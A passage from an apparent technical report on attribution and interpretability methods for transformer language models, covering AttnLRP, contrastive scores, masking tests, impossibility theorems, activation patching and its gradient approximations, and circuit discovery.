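This rule doesn't cover everything in a transformer. According to Arras and colleagues, early transformer versions of LRP applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and did not pass relevance through the MLPs. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the remaining operations:

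| Operation | How AttnLRP passes the share backward |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | In proportion to each input's contribution |
| Activation function in an MLP | Unchanged |
| Product of two computed values, such as attention weight and value vector | Half to each |
| Softmax with inputs $z_i$ and outputs $a_i$ | $R_{z_i} = z_i\,(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j})$ |
| Normalisation | Unchanged, with the divisor treated as a constant |

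AttnLRP differs from ALTI-Logit in its rule for products. Half of the score a head passes back goes to its attention weights, then through the softmax to the queries and keys. In the prompt about Mary and John, AttnLRP can therefore credit the second "John" for directing attention away from the first. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends the whole score back through the value vectors.

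Under the softmax rule, the shares passed back no longer add up exactly to the shares received. For example, raw attention scores of 2 and 0 at two positions become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a share of 1 to pass back and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. A constant term absorbs the other 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by pointing out that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so its inputs can't account for its whole output. They use a different rule for normalisation because the constant term would absorb almost everything there.

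In practice, AttnLRP multiplies the gradient by the input, with altered rules for the backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it this way for forecasting models. AttnLRP takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient and, unlike ablation, doesn't need an extra run for each additional token.

### The choice of alternative token

All of these scores change when $F$ changes from one logit to the difference between two. Yin and Neubig adapted gradient times input and ablation in this way. With $q_t$ for the logit of the target, the word the model predicted, and $q_f$ for the logit of the *foil*, the alternative that the researcher names, the two contrastive scores are:

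$$A_i^{\text{grad}} = \nabla_{x_i}(q_t - q_f) \cdot x_i, \qquad A_i^{\text{abl}} = \big(q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\setminus i})\big) - \big(q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

As with ALTI-Logit, a token's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil. Suppose the target is "barking" and the foil is "crying", and that "from" scores 5 for the target and 4.9 for the foil, while "dog" scores 2 and 0.5. "From" ranks first on the ordinary scores for "barking", but "dog" ranks first on the contrastive scores, which are 0.1 for "from" and 1.5 for "dog".

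Yin and Neubig found much the same pattern in GPT-2 with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continued with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input tends to highlight the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't distinguish "barking" from "crying" or "walking". With "crying" as the foil, the contrastive scores highlighted "dog". With "walking" as the foil, they highlighted "stop", which makes an unwelcome activity more likely, so neither word is the only reason for "barking". *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) had already made a similar point about text classifiers, where an input feature may help distinguish one label from a second but not from a third.

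An auditor who compares the output with the wrong alternative token, or foil, can get a misleading answer. If a model begins a refusal with "I", comparing that token with "Sorry" would mostly explain how the model worded its refusal, while comparing it with "Sure" comes closer to explaining why it refused. For benchmark failures, the correct answer is a natural foil.

Contrastive scores seem better than ordinary ones when the foil is clear. Yin and Neubig tested both on 12 sets of BLiMP sentence pairs, using GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The contrastive scores generally ranked the word that determines the correct grammar higher than the ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage grew as that word got farther from the prediction. In a separate experiment, contrastive scores also helped people predict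 which of two words GPT-2 would choose. But each BLiMP pair comes with its foil, so these results show little about how well the method works when a researcher has to find the foil.

### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

To test whether scores are faithful, researchers usually mask the tokens with the highest scores and measure what happens to the prediction. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used two versions of the test. In the *disruption* test they set the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens to zero and kept the rest, so the probability of the right answer should fall sharply if the scores are good. In the *recovery* test they kept only the top-scoring tokens and zeroed the others, so the probability should hold up. Subtracting the disruption result from the recovery result gives a total, where higher is better. These are some of the totals for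 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information flow routes (context mixing) | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
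| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, another way of passing the target backward through a partly linearised network. Plain attention weights did surprisingly well, beating integrated gradients on all three tasks, while rollout did worse than random scores on factual completion. The comparison did not include AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues developed and evaluated in a similar test on next-word prediction with Llama 2-7B. Their own method also scored highest, with 10.93, compared with 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input.

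A zero vector is not the embedding of any word, and a recovery test may leave only a handful of real tokens among hundreds of zero vectors. The model was not trained on such prompts. If the probability of the right answer falls, the masked words may have mattered, or the damaged prompt itself may have caused the drop. On the longer tasks, Jantsch and colleagues tried to limit the damage by masking only inside the passage or review. Achtibat and colleagues compared two masking orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves. This is fairer than one curve, but both curves still come from damaged prompts. One could instead replace each word with another natural word, but the result would then depend on the replacement, much as a contrastive score depends on the foil.

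Ranking tokens by the measured effect of removing each one can still do badly on a masking test, which removes many. You et al. ranked tokens this way for BERT on film reviews, and the ranking scored 3.14 on the difference between the two masking orders. AttnLRP scored 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75, although neither correlated closely with the ablation effects (0.25 and 0.26). A long review usually expresses its verdict several times, so removing one word changes little. On shorter sentences, CP-LRP correlated better with the ablation effects (0.52 against 0.22), but AttnLRP did slightly better at masking. So "faithful" can mean that a score predicts the effect of removing one token or of removing many, and the best method depends on which is meant.

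Attribution scores can be tested without masking by using a prompt with a known answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant text, checked that Llama-2-7B could retrieve it, and measured how much of the total score fell on the system prompt, the password sentence and the final question. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the total fell on the irrelevant text, often on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". At 10,000 tokens, the share was over 90%. They tested seven methods, including gradient times input but not integrated gradients or AttnLRP. The measure can also make a method look worse than it is, because thousands of tiny scores on the irrelevant text can add up to more than a high score on the password, even if the password ranks first. Still, many of the highlighted words in a heat map of a long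 prompt are likely to be noise.

### The impossibility theorems

Even if the scores pass every such test, an auditor may still draw the wrong conclusion from them, because she usually wants to know what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of scores cannot be used to answer this question in general.

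Their results apply to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$, which may be a single baseline input:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(F, x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, F(X)$$

A method is *linear* if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If $F(x) = \sum_j F_j(x_j)$, with no interaction between features, then the score of feature *j* must equal the score it would get from $F_j$ alone. This condition applies to the method, so the model itself can be nonlinear. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

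The simplest case has one input, which goes from a baseline of 0 to an actual value of 1. Compare $f(x) = x$ with the earlier function $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$:

| | $f(x) = x$ | $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any complete attribution | **1** | **1** |
| Slope at the input | 1 | −1 |
| Output if the input rises to 1.1 | **1.1** | **0.88** |

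With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, 1 − 0 = 1 for both functions. Someone who read a score of 1 as "more of this raises the output" would be right about $f$ but wrong about $g$. Ablation also gives 1 for both functions, although its scores don't always satisfy completeness, as the scores adding up to 72 showed.

The theorem extends this to any number of features, provided the class of models is rich enough. For any behaviour the user might suspect near the input, the class must contain models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions farther away. Neural networks with ReLU activations compute piecewise linear functions, so they meet this condition at moderate sizes. Inputs must also be able to vary continuously around the example, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood.

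Under these conditions, one can pick any score and any behaviour near the input, and some model in the class will have both. A score of zero is compatible with a model that reacts strongly to the feature, and a large positive score with one that ignores it nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of a user who has to decide between two claims about the model from its scores alone. Let *sensitivity* be her chance of accepting the second claim when it is true, and *specificity* her chance of keeping to the first when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule she uses,

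$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing does.

Two practical tasks fail for this reason. *Recourse* means finding out in which direction to change a feature, for example whether a higher credit score would help or hurt a loan application. *Spurious feature identification* means finding out whether the model reacts at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An auditor faces the same tasks when checking whether a rewording would make a refusal more likely, or whether the model's advice depends on the user's name.

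Training may never produce the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how scores behave on average. For the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they showed that for certain baselines a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope at the input more than a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on almost all of the recourse and spurious-feature tasks. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

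None of these networks was a language model, and the proofs assume inputs that vary continuously, which tokens don't. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A token position can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so the argument seems to apply to language models too, but the error rates from small image networks may not carry over to a chat model.

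### What a direct query can settle

The theorems cover only what a user can infer from the scores alone, without further assumptions about the model or how it was trained. If the model is linear, all the usual methods describe it correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is reliable for questions about small enough changes. In the table, the slopes of 1 and −1 distinguish $f$ from $g$. But replacing one word with another is rarely a small change to an embedding.

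A user who can run the model doesn't have to infer its behaviour from scores. To find out what happens at 1.1, she can put in 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many such queries the spurious-feature task requires. Suppose the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Testing *n* randomly chosen changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability

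$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, five queries detect the dependence about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and for ten features it takes roughly 20,000 queries to raise the detection rate above 90%.

Narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. If an auditor wants to know whether a model would still have complied had the user claimed to be a teacher instead of a nurse, she can change the word and run the prompt again. Testing twenty other professions takes twenty more runs. A high score for "nurse" might lead her to try changing that word, which is probably the best use of token scores, but the rerun provides the evidence. Her results cover only the professions she tried, and she can't try every combination of changes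 to a long prompt.

### Different computations with the same scores

Direct queries still treat the model as a function from prompts to outputs, and the same function can have more than one internal computation behind it. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ is a simple case. One network could multiply the first two inputs and then the third, while another multiplies the last two first. You and colleagues compared the scores for inputs 2, 3 and 4. The row for integrated gradients follows from the formula with a baseline of zero:

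| Method | Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | Computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |
| AttnLRP's half-and-half rule | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |

Ablation and integrated gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so they can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. This is desirable in a score meant to measure influence on the output, but it also means that an auditor can't infer from the scores how a network computes its output.

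AttnLRP scores depend on the order of multiplication, but they don't describe the mechanism. Someone who saw only the scores 6, 6 and 12 couldn't tell whether the third input mattered more or entered the calculation later. You et al. found the same effect in two small image classifiers that had identical weights and outputs but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and almost no correlation with the effects of ablation. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so this experiment can't be repeated directly on a standard transformer.

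Even if two networks give the same output on every possible prompt, the difference inside them matters when someone wants to edit or retrain one of them, because a change to an intermediate step such as $x_1x_2$ has no counterpart in a network that never computes it. In practice, an auditor also knows only that two explanations match on the prompts she has tried, not on every possible prompt.

Finding the intermediate steps requires scores for the parts of the network as well as for the input tokens. AttnLRP produces both in one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues used it on Phi-1.5, a small language model that continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold places. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary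 treats of the candy store". Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much the first one contributed to "Arctic".

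## Activation patching and its gradient approximation

A researcher can test what one component contributes by replacing its activation and leaving the rest of the model alone. Using zeros as the replacement has the same drawback as in masking tests, since the answer may change only because the model doesn't work properly with such an input. *Activation patching* instead takes the replacement from another run of the same model, on a prompt that differs in one respect.

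### One patch, step by step

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a pair of prompts for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". A patch then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
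2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with its saved clean value, and let the later layers compute their outputs as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference.

Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after the patch. The patch restored 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs, or 75%. Repeating this for other components gives each a score.

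Nanda first patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patching at the position of the second name had any effect, because the prompts differ nowhere else. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position without passing through the words in between. This shows where the information about the second name is stored, but not what the model does with it. Nanda points out that the result would look the same if the model copied the second name to the final position and only then checked whether it had occurred before.

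A single pair of prompts can also be misleading because of fixed biases in the model. GPT-2 small, for example, has a bias that raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", which is a third of the total logit difference in Nanda's example. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped removes this bias.

### Restoring a behaviour and destroying it

*Denoising* copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component can restore the behaviour. The reverse, *noising*, copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether changing the component destroys the behaviour.

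The two tests can disagree. Imagine two heads that both carry the information the model needs. In one model the later layers need both heads, and in another either head is enough:

| Patch applied to one head | Model needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Corrupted activation into the clean run | Destroys the answer | No effect |

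Nanda considers a restored answer much stronger evidence than a lost one. That seems right when patching a component does restore the answer, since there are many ways to break an answer and few ways to restore the correct one. But a component that doesn't restore the answer may still be essential, as the first column shows. An auditor who wants to know which parts of a model are involved in a refusal would benefit from patching in both directions.

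### Following a single connection

Patching a head changes the residual stream input to every later component, so the result combines all of the head's effects. *Path patching* isolates one of these effects by changing the output of one component (the sender) only in the input to another (the receiver). Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract the sender's old output from the receiver's input and add the new one. If the receiver is an attention head, she can do this separately for its queries, keys and values.

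Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backward from the answer, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. For a prompt in which John gives something to Mary, its main steps are:

| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Record at the position after the first "John" which name came just before |
| Duplicate Token and Induction Heads | Detect, at the second "John", that this name has already occurred |
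| S-Inhibition Heads | Carry this signal to the final position, where it changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads |
| Name Mover Heads | Attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it to the output |

An auditor can learn from several token scores that "Mary" supported the prediction. She can also learn from the circuit that the repeated "John" starts a chain of steps that suppresses "John" as an answer, and which heads to change to test or interfere with that chain.

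### Two mentions of one name

A recent token-scoring method, UNPACK, does capture part of this mechanism (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026, *Every Component is a Lookup*). It starts from the logit of a chosen word and works backward through the queries, keys and values of the attention heads, and through the MLP neurons, to the token embeddings. It needs one ordinary run and no interventions. On 100 prompts for GPT-2 small, its best version gave the correct name the highest score 97% of the time.

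That result could simply reflect copying, because a model that copies "Mary" will give credit to the place where "Mary" stands. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the two mentions of "John" and asked how much each one supported "John" as the answer, relative to "Mary". For comparison they used prompts with three different names, in which nothing repeats and the suppression should not start. The scores are percentages of the total positive credit:

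| Prompt | Word being explained | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" occurs twice | "John" | First "John" | 22.2 |
| "John" occurs twice | "John" | Second "John" | 7.3 |
| Three different names | The third name | Third name | 23.9 |
| Three different names | The second name | Third name | 8.7 |

Mentioning a name normally supports that name as the answer, with a score of over 20. The second "John" scored only 7.3, about the same as an unrelated name in that position, while the first "John" kept its support. The difference went in the same direction in five Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in three of them the second mention counted against "John".

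So token scores can reflect suppression if the method follows queries and values as well as keys. (Versions that followed only the keys found a gap of 3 to 7 points instead of 12 to 15.) But an auditor who saw only the 7.3 would probably conclude that the second "John" had little to do with the answer, although it triggers the whole mechanism. Its score is low because it supports "John" as a copy of the name and opposes "John" as a repetition, and the two effects nearly cancel. Chen and colleagues could recognise this because they had the control prompts and already knew the circuit.

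UNPACK can also start from a head instead of the output, to find which earlier heads fed into it. In at least 95% of these traces, the heads that Wang and colleagues identified were among the 100 strongest contributors, with median ranks between 1 and 3. For each connection, though, Chen and colleagues looked only at the queries, keys or values, depending on which the known circuit uses. They acknowledge that ranking by total credit favours MLPs and early heads that happen to lie on many paths, and that choosing the right filter requires a hypothesis in advance. The method also describes only what happened in the run, so they present it as a complement to patching.

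### When other components compensate

Even an exact patch can make an important component look irrelevant because of *self-repair*, in which other components compensate for the one a researcher has removed. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of self-repair that earlier work had identified. Backup heads can take over the function of an ablated head. Some MLP neurons normally erase part of what earlier layers wrote, and they erase less when those layers write less. Finally, layer normalisation divides by the size of the residual stream, so when one contribution disappears, the others grow.

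They add a fourth source, inside the attention head. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Removing the first position's attention score shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0, because all the weight moves to the third position.

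Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights and found them in every input they examined. The average ranged from 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. Patching components one at a time therefore shows only what happens if one component changes and nothing else does. An auditor who plans to disable a mechanism may find it more useful to know which components she would have to disable together.

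### From many runs to one gradient

Exact patching takes one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to patch one by one.

*Attribution patching* estimates the effects from a gradient. Write $M(a)$ for the logit difference as a function of one component's activation, with everything before that component held fixed. If $a$ is the clean activation and $a'$ the corrupted one, the exact effect of the patch is $M(a') - M(a)$. For a small change, a function is close to its tangent, so

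$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

Saving the activations takes one forward pass on each prompt, and a single backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradient for every component. After that, each score takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. Nanda restores the behaviour instead of destroying it, which means multiplying the gradient from the corrupted run by the clean activation minus the corrupted one. Nanda estimates that the approximation is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for covering every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

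Scores within one layer also add up, so the score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores. They add up because the method treats the model as linear, which also causes its errors. According to Nanda, the estimate is decent for small activations such as a single head's output and poor for large ones such as the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends it for finding candidates, which the researcher should then check with exact patches. A false positive leads to one extra run, but a false negative is serious because nobody will check a component with a score near zero.

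### The same formula for tokens and components

The formula doesn't depend on where in the model $a$ is. If one applies it to a token's embedding $x_i$, with $b_i$ as the embedding of the replacement token, the estimated effect of the patch is $(b_i - x_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F(x)$. Input attribution usually subtracts in the other order, the original output minus the changed one, which reverses the sign:

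$$A_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F(x)$$

This is the gradient times the difference between the input and a baseline, which becomes gradient times input when the baseline is zero. Token scores and component scores of this kind are therefore the same calculation at different depths of the network. Edin and colleagues used the same backward pass for both, with the embedding of a space as each token's replacement.

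The two uses differ a lot in practice because their baselines differ. The clean and corrupted prompts about John and Mary differ in one token, so $x_i - b_i$ is zero everywhere else and the second name gets the entire score. At the embedding layer, the method therefore only identifies the token the researcher chose to change. She learns something new only by applying the formula in later layers, where the effects of that token have spread to other positions and components. Token scores with a zero baseline are informative about a single prompt because they don't rely on a minimal pair, but for the same reason they can't isolate one feature of the prompt.

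The shared formula also means that component scores inherit the weaknesses of gradients.

### When an attention weight is saturated

When only one key changes, the head's weight on that position is a sigmoid of its attention score *s*, measured relative to the other positions:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose *s* is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted prompt. The weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878, so the head goes from copying almost everything from this position to copying very little. But at *s* = 6 the sigmoid is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.00247. Multiplying this slope by the change in *s*, −8, gives an estimate of −0.020, which is more than 40 times too small.

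The direction of the patch matters here. At *s* = −2 the slope is 0.105, so an estimate that starts from the corrupted run gives 0.840, close to the true change of 0.878. Computing the estimate in both directions would therefore have revealed this error, but it would miss others. For a change from *s* = 6 to *s* = −6, the slope is nearly zero at both ends, so both estimates have magnitude 0.030, while the true change has magnitude 0.995.

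Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked as unimportant were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights considerably. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the softmax with the new query or key to get the exact change in the attention weights, then multiplies that change by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, it would use −0.878 for the change in the weight and approximate only the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

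AtP\* also addresses a second type of false negative, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01 and the component drops far down the ranking. To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In at least some of the passes, the effects then no longer nearly cancel. In one test, two of the three worst errors that this step corrected involved components whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation.

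Kramár and colleagues compared methods by counting the forward passes a researcher needs to find the most important components when checking candidates in each method's ranked order. Ordinary attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* did better still. In one test on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recalculating the softmax. They also proposed patching random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on what AtP\* may have missed. An auditor would need such a bound before claiming that no other components were involved.

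### Using more of the curve

Instead of recalculating one nonlinear step exactly, one can sample the function at several points between the clean and corrupted activations, as integrated gradients does for inputs. Or one can keep the starting point and account for how the slope changes there. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take the second approach. With $\delta = a' - a$, their corrected estimate is

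$$\hat\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the activation. The matrix itself would be enormous, but $H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass. They also split the patch into several smaller steps and apply the correction at each one. The sigmoid example shows why this can be necessary:

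| Estimate of the change in attention weight | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact change | **−0.878** |
| Attribution patching | −0.020 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.098 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.920 |
| Average gradient at the midpoints of five segments | −0.887 |

The correction barely helps in a single step, because the sigmoid is so flat at *s* = 6 that even its curvature there gives little information about the drop farther away. But the size of the correction relative to the first estimate is a useful warning. Zhang and Wang call this ratio the reliability score and recommend rechecking components that score above 0.3. In the example, the score is about 4.

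On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. An auditor who rechecked the flagged components would do a fair amount of unnecessary patching, but much less than if she patched every component.

Zhang and Wang measured accuracy by the average error on the five heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

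| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | **3.0** | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | **17.3** |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | **3.5** | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | **48.7** | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | **56.9** | – |

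The correction with five steps takes as many backward passes as integrated gradients with ten, and the two perform about equally well. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients for each head on the models with 8 billion parameters or more, because they estimated it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. On factual recall, even the corrected estimates for the most important components were off by around half of the range, so a method that does well on the Mary and John prompts can do badly on other tasks. Factual recall may be an unusually hard case, because its corrupted prompts contained a random token, which can change the activations much more than swapping one name for another.

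One of the errors on GPT-2 involved head 11 in layer 4, which Wang and colleagues classed as a Previous Token Head in the indirect-object circuit. It had the seventh-largest effect under exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed a head whose output the Induction Heads use to detect the repeated name. The correction moved the head to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it even without the correction.

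Zhang and Wang also argue that fixing one nonlinearity near the component, as AtP\* does, can't remove most of the error. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The argument is plausible, but their comparison doesn't include AtP\*, which scores components at a different level of detail. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy AtP\* loses this way.

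A simpler method is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. They measured a small representative sample of neurons exactly, shifted all the other estimates by the median error, and used the remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest scores. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to measure the neurons with the largest scores.

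However, the correction did not noticeably help to find the ten most important neurons, because both approaches already found nearly all of them. Reusing errors from earlier prompts was riskier, as it reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. The method offers little to an auditor who mainly wants a shortlist of suspicious components, but it may be more useful for measuring many small effects.

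### Scoring connections and joint effects

All of these corrections are meant to estimate the effect of changing one component by itself more accurately. If components compensate for each other, even an exact estimate may not help a researcher find the circuit.

Circuit methods often score connections instead of components. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) is the gradient version of path patching. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, so one backward pass scores every connection. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces that gradient with the average gradient at several points between the two prompts. These points usually come from blending the prompts' token embeddings and running the model on each blend.

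The method that Edin and colleagues propose, called GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes the backward pass itself. In the example with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the gradient with respect to each of the first two attention scores is zero, just as the exact effect is. The general formula shows why:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention score of position *j*, $s_j$ is its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to that weight. If all positions with substantial weight contribute the same thing, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero, and only positions with tiny weights affect the gradient with respect to the attention scores. GIM therefore calculates this gradient as though the softmax had spread its weight more evenly, so that positions whose contributions differ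 count for more. The result approximates the effect of changing several attention scores at once.

GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, so the other contributions don't appear to grow when one shrinks. It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two computed values, much as AttnLRP does. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query equal to 4*x* and a key equal to 5*x*. At *x* = 3 their product is 180, so setting *x* to zero would reduce it by 180. Gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key.

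They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring connections and replaces everything outside them with activations from the other prompt. The score averages how much of the full model's performance the circuits preserve. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer. The averages cover four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks that include indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions:

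| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes (context mixing) | 0.40 |
| EAP | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | **2.13** |

Exact patching of individual connections took too much compute to run on most of the benchmark. On GPT-2 small, it scored slightly higher than GIM on the indirect-object task (2.30 against 2.24). On Qwen-2.5, with half a billion parameters, GIM scored higher on both the same task (2.02 against 1.21) and multiple-choice questions (2.47 against 0.85), so a gradient method found better circuits in that model than the exact measurements gradient methods were supposed to approximate.

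Zhang and Wang, by contrast, found that GIM did worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they compared its scores with exact patches of individual components. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. The two findings are compatible because GIM estimates what happens when several attention scores change together, which should differ from the effect of changing one component alone. Edin and colleagues themselves say that the choice of method depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes a change will always affect all the interacting attention scores. GIM's lead over EAP-IG also nearly disappeared on the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores.

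Exact patching or a second-order estimate is better for an auditor who wants to know how much one head mattered on a given prompt. But GIM looks stronger for finding a circuit that still works when she removes the rest of the model, at least on this benchmark.

### Keeping positions apart

Many automatic methods add up a connection's scores over all token positions before ranking it. The indirect-object circuit shows why this is a poor idea, since its heads do different jobs at the second "John" and at the final "to". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the sum can go wrong. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, and a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

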